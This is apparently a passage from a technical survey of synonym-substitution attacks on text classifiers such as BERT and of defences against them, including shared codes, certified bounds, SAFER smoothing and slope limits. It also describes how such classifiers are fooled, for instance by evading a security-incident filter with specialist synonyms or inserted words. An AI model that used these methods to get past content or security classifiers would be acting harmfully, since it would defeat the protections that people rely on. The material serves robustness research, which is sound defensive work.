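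1. If a word has no code yet, the program looks for synonyms that already have one, and gives the word the code of the closest.
2. If there are none, the word becomes its own code.
3. The program gives the same code to all the word's synonyms that still lack one.

The developer then trains the classifier on encoded texts in the usual way. A swap within a group has no effect because the classifier receives the same input. In tests by Wang and colleagues, encoding lowered BERT's accuracy on unattacked film reviews from 92.3 to 89.5 percent but raised its accuracy under PWWS from 40.7 to 89.3 percent. Retraining on PWWS examples raised accuracy under that attack to only 52.2 percent.

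Words that belong to two synonym groups are the weak points. Yang and colleagues give the example of "substantial", which has two sets of synonyms but can have only one code, so an attacker can change the classifier's input by replacing it with a synonym from the set that doesn't share its code. When they repeated the test with up to eight synonyms per word, instead of the four they say the original used, BERT's accuracy under PWWS was 72.3 percent.

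Their own method moves word vectors instead of merging words. During training, it pulls each word's vector towards those of its synonyms and pushes it away from those of randomly chosen words until they are a set distance apart. "Substantial" can then stay fairly close to both groups of synonyms.

A shared code also erases distinctions that the classifier may need. Wang and colleagues tested this by replacing 10 percent of the words in news stories with arbitrary words, which lowered a classifier's accuracy by only 2.4 percent. But a news story's topic is usually clear even without a few of its words. A film reviewer, by contrast, might use "cheap" to criticize the effects and "inexpensive" to praise thrift, and a classifier can't distinguish the two words if they share a code.

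### Proving that no replacement works

An attack that fails may have missed a combination of replacements that would change the label. Certified robustness is a proof that no allowed combination does so.

The proof is short for a linear classifier, which adds up word weights as the naive Bayes spam filter does. For a text with words x₁, …, xₙ, the score is

f(x) = b + Σᵢ w(xᵢ)

where b is a constant called the bias, and the sign of the score decides the label. Let S(xᵢ) contain the word xᵢ and all its allowed synonyms. Each replacement affects only its own term, so the lowest score an attacker can reach is

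f_min(x) = b + Σᵢ min { w(s) : s in S(xᵢ) }

If the original score and f_min are both positive, no combination of synonyms can change the label. Ten synonyms for each of three words give 1,331 possible texts, but the defender only has to look up 33 weights.

Suppose a company's classifier gives positive scores to reports of security incidents, and someone submits "malware infected printer". The weights here are invented.

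| Term | Original text | Worst general synonyms | With one specialist synonym added |
|---|---|---|---|
| First word | malware, 1.2 | virus, 0.5 | implant, 0.2 |
| Second word | infected, 0.4 | contaminated, 0.1 | contaminated, 0.1 |
| Third word | printer, −0.3 | copier, −0.5 | copier, −0.5 |
| Bias | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Score | 1.4 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

With the general synonyms, the worst case is still positive, so the label is certified. Security researchers sometimes call malware an "implant", a word that appears mostly in medical messages in the classifier's training data. If the attacker can also use this word, the worst case becomes negative and the label is no longer certified.

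The failure means that a successful text exists, but it is "implant contaminated copier", which few readers would find plausible. A certificate has to cover every combination on the list, including absurd ones. If the attacker could replace only two words, the largest possible falls in the score would be 1.0 and 0.3. These would leave it at 0.1, so the label would be certified again.

### Interval bounds for neural networks

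In a neural network, the effect of one replacement depends on the other words, so the defender can't choose the worst synonym for each word separately. Interval bound propagation calculates a range that must contain every possible result:

1. For each number in a word's vector, it finds the lowest and highest values among the word and its synonyms.
2. At each weighted sum, it gets the lower bound by using the low value where the weight is positive and the high value where it is negative. It gets the upper bound the other way round.
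3. It carries these ranges through the remaining layers to the final scores.

If the lowest possible score for the correct label is above the highest possible score for every other label, the text is certified.

The ranges are often too wide. Suppose a word has the vector (1, 0) and its only synonym has (0, 1). A network that adds the two numbers gets 1 for either word. The interval method tracks only the range of each number, 0 to 1, so it puts the sum between 0 and 2. That range includes sums from vectors such as (0, 0), which belong to neither word. This error can grow from layer to layer, so a failed certificate doesn't prove that a successful attack exists, whereas for a linear classifier it does.

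Developers can train a network to keep the ranges narrow, but this costs accuracy and time. Yang and colleagues compared several defences on full-length film reviews, using the same definition of synonyms for attacks and defences:

| Defence | Convolutional network: ordinary accuracy | Under PWWS | BERT: ordinary accuracy | Under PWWS | Minutes per training pass, recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
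| None | 89.7% | 0.6% | 92.4% | 16.6% | 1 |
| Interval bounds | 81.7% | 75.9% | – | – | 48 |
| Shared codes | 87.6% | 62.2% | 89.9% | 72.3% | 1 |
| Adversarial training on word vectors | 84.8% | 74.0% | 81.3% | 65.1% | 6 |
| Moving synonyms together | 88.1% | 81.1% | 91.3% | 81.2% | 1 |

Moving synonyms closer together worked best against this attack and had little downside, but it doesn't guarantee robustness. Of these defences, only interval bounds can certify a text as robust, and Yang and colleagues did not test them on BERT because the bounds are too loose for that model.

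### Voting over random synonyms

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) certifies BERT's robustness while treating the model as a black box. The method, a form of randomised smoothing, makes many copies of a text and replaces each word in each copy with a random choice from a set of related words. The classifier labels every copy, and the method outputs the most common label.

If an attacker changes a word to a synonym, the new word's set of random replacements largely overlaps with the old one, so the vote can't change much. Let q(xᵢ) be the smallest share of word xᵢ's set that it has in common with the set of any of its synonyms. If the attacker may change every word, a label's share of the vote can shift by at most

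Q = 1 − q(x₁) × q(x₂) × … × q(xₙ)

The label is certified if the winner's lead over the runner-up is greater than 2Q, since the winner can lose Q and the runner-up can gain Q. Suppose the vote is 90 percent to 10 percent, a lead of 0.80, and the overlap is 95 percent for every word that has synonyms. The label is certified with nine such words, where 2Q is 0.74, but not with ten, where 2Q is 0.803.

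The method estimates the vote from a sample of copies, so its certificates hold only with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99 percent. It also has to run the classifier many times for each text.

With a convolutional network, Ye and colleagues certified the correct label for 81.16 percent of film reviews and 24.92 percent of Amazon reviews. The better of two interval methods certified 79.74 and 14.00 percent. With BERT, Ye and colleagues certified 87.35 percent of film reviews.

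The size of the random replacement sets controls the trade-off between ordinary and certified accuracy. These are the results for the convolutional network on film reviews:

| Maximum words in each set | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47% | 65.58% |
| 50 | 88.48% | 77.32% |
| 100 | 88.09% | 81.16% |
| 250 | 84.83% | 79.98% |
| 1,000 | 67.54% | 65.13% |

Small synonym sets overlap too little to certify many texts. With very large sets, the altered copies lose so much of the original meaning that the classifier mislabels many unaltered reviews. *Text-CRS* (2023) refines the method by choosing close synonyms more often than distant ones.

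### Limiting slope and curvature

A newer approach limits how fast the classifier's output can change as its input changes. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, calculate a bound Mⱼ on the slope of an output F with respect to each input number j. If replacing words changes each input number j by δⱼ, F can change by at most Σⱼ Mⱼ|δⱼ|. Training penalises large values of M along with classification errors.

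Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, add a penalty on curvature, which is how quickly the slope itself changes. With Tⱼₖ as a bound on the second derivatives, they prove that

|F(x + δ) − F(x)| ≤ Σⱼ Mⱼ|δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ Tⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ|

The second sum makes the guarantee looser, although they describe the result as tighter. M limits the slope everywhere in the permitted range, so the first sum is already a valid bound, and the second only adds a positive number to it. If M is 2, T is 4 and the input changes by 0.1, the first sum allows a change of 0.20 and the full formula allows 0.22. Penalising curvature may still help in practice by making the trained network smoother.

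Bouri and colleagues tested S-GBT on two older kinds of network. The largest gain they reported was 23.4 percentage points, on a convolutional network that sorts questions by topic. Under a particle swarm attack, that network was 90.7 percent accurate with S-GBT and 67.3 percent accurate with the 2025 method. These figures measure accuracy against one attack, although Bouri and colleagues call them "certified robust accuracy", and they don't report what share of texts had a certificate.

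The two scores also seem to count different texts. S-GBT's score covers only texts that the network labelled correctly before the attack, which is how it can exceed the network's ordinary accuracy of 63.3 percent. Bouri and Saoud describe attacking randomly chosen texts, and the 2026 comparison repeats their figures unchanged. Multiplying S-GBT's score by its ordinary accuracy gives an estimate for all texts. These are the results under PWWS:

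| Texts | Network | Ordinary accuracy: no defence | Ordinary accuracy: S-GBT | S-GBT as reported | S-GBT, all texts (estimate) | 2025 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Convolutional | 89.7% | 79.4% | 80.3% | 63.8% | 76.3% |
| Film reviews | Recurrent | 89.1% | 88.4% | 86.1% | 76.1% | 76.8% |
| Questions by topic | Convolutional | 72.6% | 63.3% | 88.6% | 56.1% | 66.2% |
| Questions by topic | Recurrent | 74.7% | 66.4% | 88.0% | 58.4% | 67.0% |

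On this estimate, S-GBT does worse than the 2025 method in all four cases, and it also does worse under the two other attacks in the study. It loses up to about ten points of accuracy on unaltered texts, which outweighs its gain in robustness on the texts it still labels correctly.

### Words outside the list

A certificate for synonyms covers only the synonyms the defender has listed, and Bouri and Saoud call it unrealistic to assume that the defender knows the attacker's list. In their comparison, BERT protected by SAFER labels 9.5 percent of film reviews correctly under TextFooler, slightly less than the 10.3 percent for BERT with no defence. They don't explain the figure. It is probably low because TextFooler accepts words with a similarity of 0.5 or 0.7, depending on the version, while Ye and colleagues certified only synonyms with a similarity of at least 0.8. If so, it is compatible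 with the certified accuracy of 87.35 percent that Ye and colleagues report.

The defender can train a specialist embedding too and add its synonyms to the list, but longer lists make certification harder. They widen the intervals in one method and reduce the overlap between replacement sets in the other, so the defender certifies fewer texts or gives up more ordinary accuracy. In the example, the defender would add "implant" and retrain until the word's weight is high enough for the certificate to hold. The classifier may then mistake messages about dental implants for security incidents.

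Specialist lists also contain mistakes. An embedding trained on security papers may place "encrypt" next to "decrypt", and a defence built on it would train the classifier to ignore the difference. Rare terms are also a problem for BERT, which splits unfamiliar words into pieces. Yang and colleagues had to add whole words to its vocabulary before they could move those words' vectors. Accuracy under the PWWS attack was 81.2 percent when the vocabulary covered the 50,000 most frequent words, but 64.7 percent when it covered 30,000. Many technical terms would be too rare to appear in even the larger vocabulary.

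Limiting the slope requires no list, because the bound applies to any change up to a given size, but the defender still has to choose that size. "Malware" and "implant" may be far apart in a general embedding, and a limit wide enough to include both would also include many unrelated words.

These certificates do not cover inserted text. The original message in the example scores 1.4, so adding five words with a weight of −0.3 each lowers the score to −0.1 without replacing anything. A defender could certify a linear classifier against a fixed number of added words by assuming that each has the lowest weight in the vocabulary. If that weight were −1.5, the example message could not be certified against even one added word. Bouri and colleagues' method also covers only changes that keep the number of words the same, which excludes most rewriting by language models.

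Adversarial training can include added words, as Lowd and Meek's did, but it offers no guarantee against a new selection of them.

### Large language models as classifiers

Large language models have learned from far more text than BERT, but evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed on whether they cope better with unfamiliar synonyms. In the label-only attacks by Guo and colleagues, all three general-purpose models were clearly harder to fool than BERT on Yelp reviews. On single-sentence film reviews, only the GPT model was clearly harder to fool, and Vicuna did worse than BERT.

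The results on short reviews are harder to interpret, because many of the altered sentences may no longer have had their original label. If a replacement makes a hostile review favourable, a classifier that correctly labels it favourable is counted as fooled. Yoo and Qi suspect that this happened when they compared BERT with RoBERTa. Attacks that took replacements from counter-fitted GloVe succeeded less often on RoBERTa than on BERT, at 34 percent compared with 43 on full-length film reviews. RoBERTa appeared weaker when a language model chose the words, at 82 percent compared with 77. They suggest that RoBERTa was more often correct about reviews whose label really had changed. The same effect could make a capable large model look less robust than it is.

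Using a larger model doesn't seem to protect a classifier reliably. When Lin and colleagues attacked AI reviewers, TextFooler succeeded about as often against GPT-4o as against the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Przybyła and colleagues also found no consistent advantage for classifiers much larger than BERT.

In 2026, Bethany and colleagues tested fact-checking systems based on large language models and found that they almost always withstood word changes. However, the attacker had to choose the words using a surrogate model, and the systems could look up evidence. Neither condition applies to a language model that labels a review from its wording alone. Most of the models in these studies date from 2023 and 2024. A fair test of how model size affects robustness would need several models from one current family, the same attacker access to each model, and human labels for the altered texts.

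### Comparing topic models with neural classifiers

Eisenhofer and colleagues needed about 704 word changes to make a topic model select a chosen reviewer, while TextFooler needed about 13 to change BERT's label for a full-length film review. Much of this difference comes from the length of the texts, so the counts alone are little evidence that the older technology is more robust. The papers averaged 7,649 words and the reviews 215, which means the attacks changed about 9 percent of the words in the papers and 6 percent in the reviews.

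A topic model's output depends on the proportions of words in a text, so the number of words an attacker has to change grows with the text's length. If we assume for simplicity that the attacker has to move 5 percent of the words from one topic to another, the attack takes about 382 changes in the average paper and 11 in the average review.

The tasks also differed, since one attacker had to overtake rival reviewers in a ranking and the other only had to push a score past one half. The 704 changes came from a test that allowed unlimited hidden edits, whereas TextFooler had to find a visible replacement for each word it changed. To compare the two technologies, researchers would have to train both on the same texts for the same task and allow the attacker the same edits.
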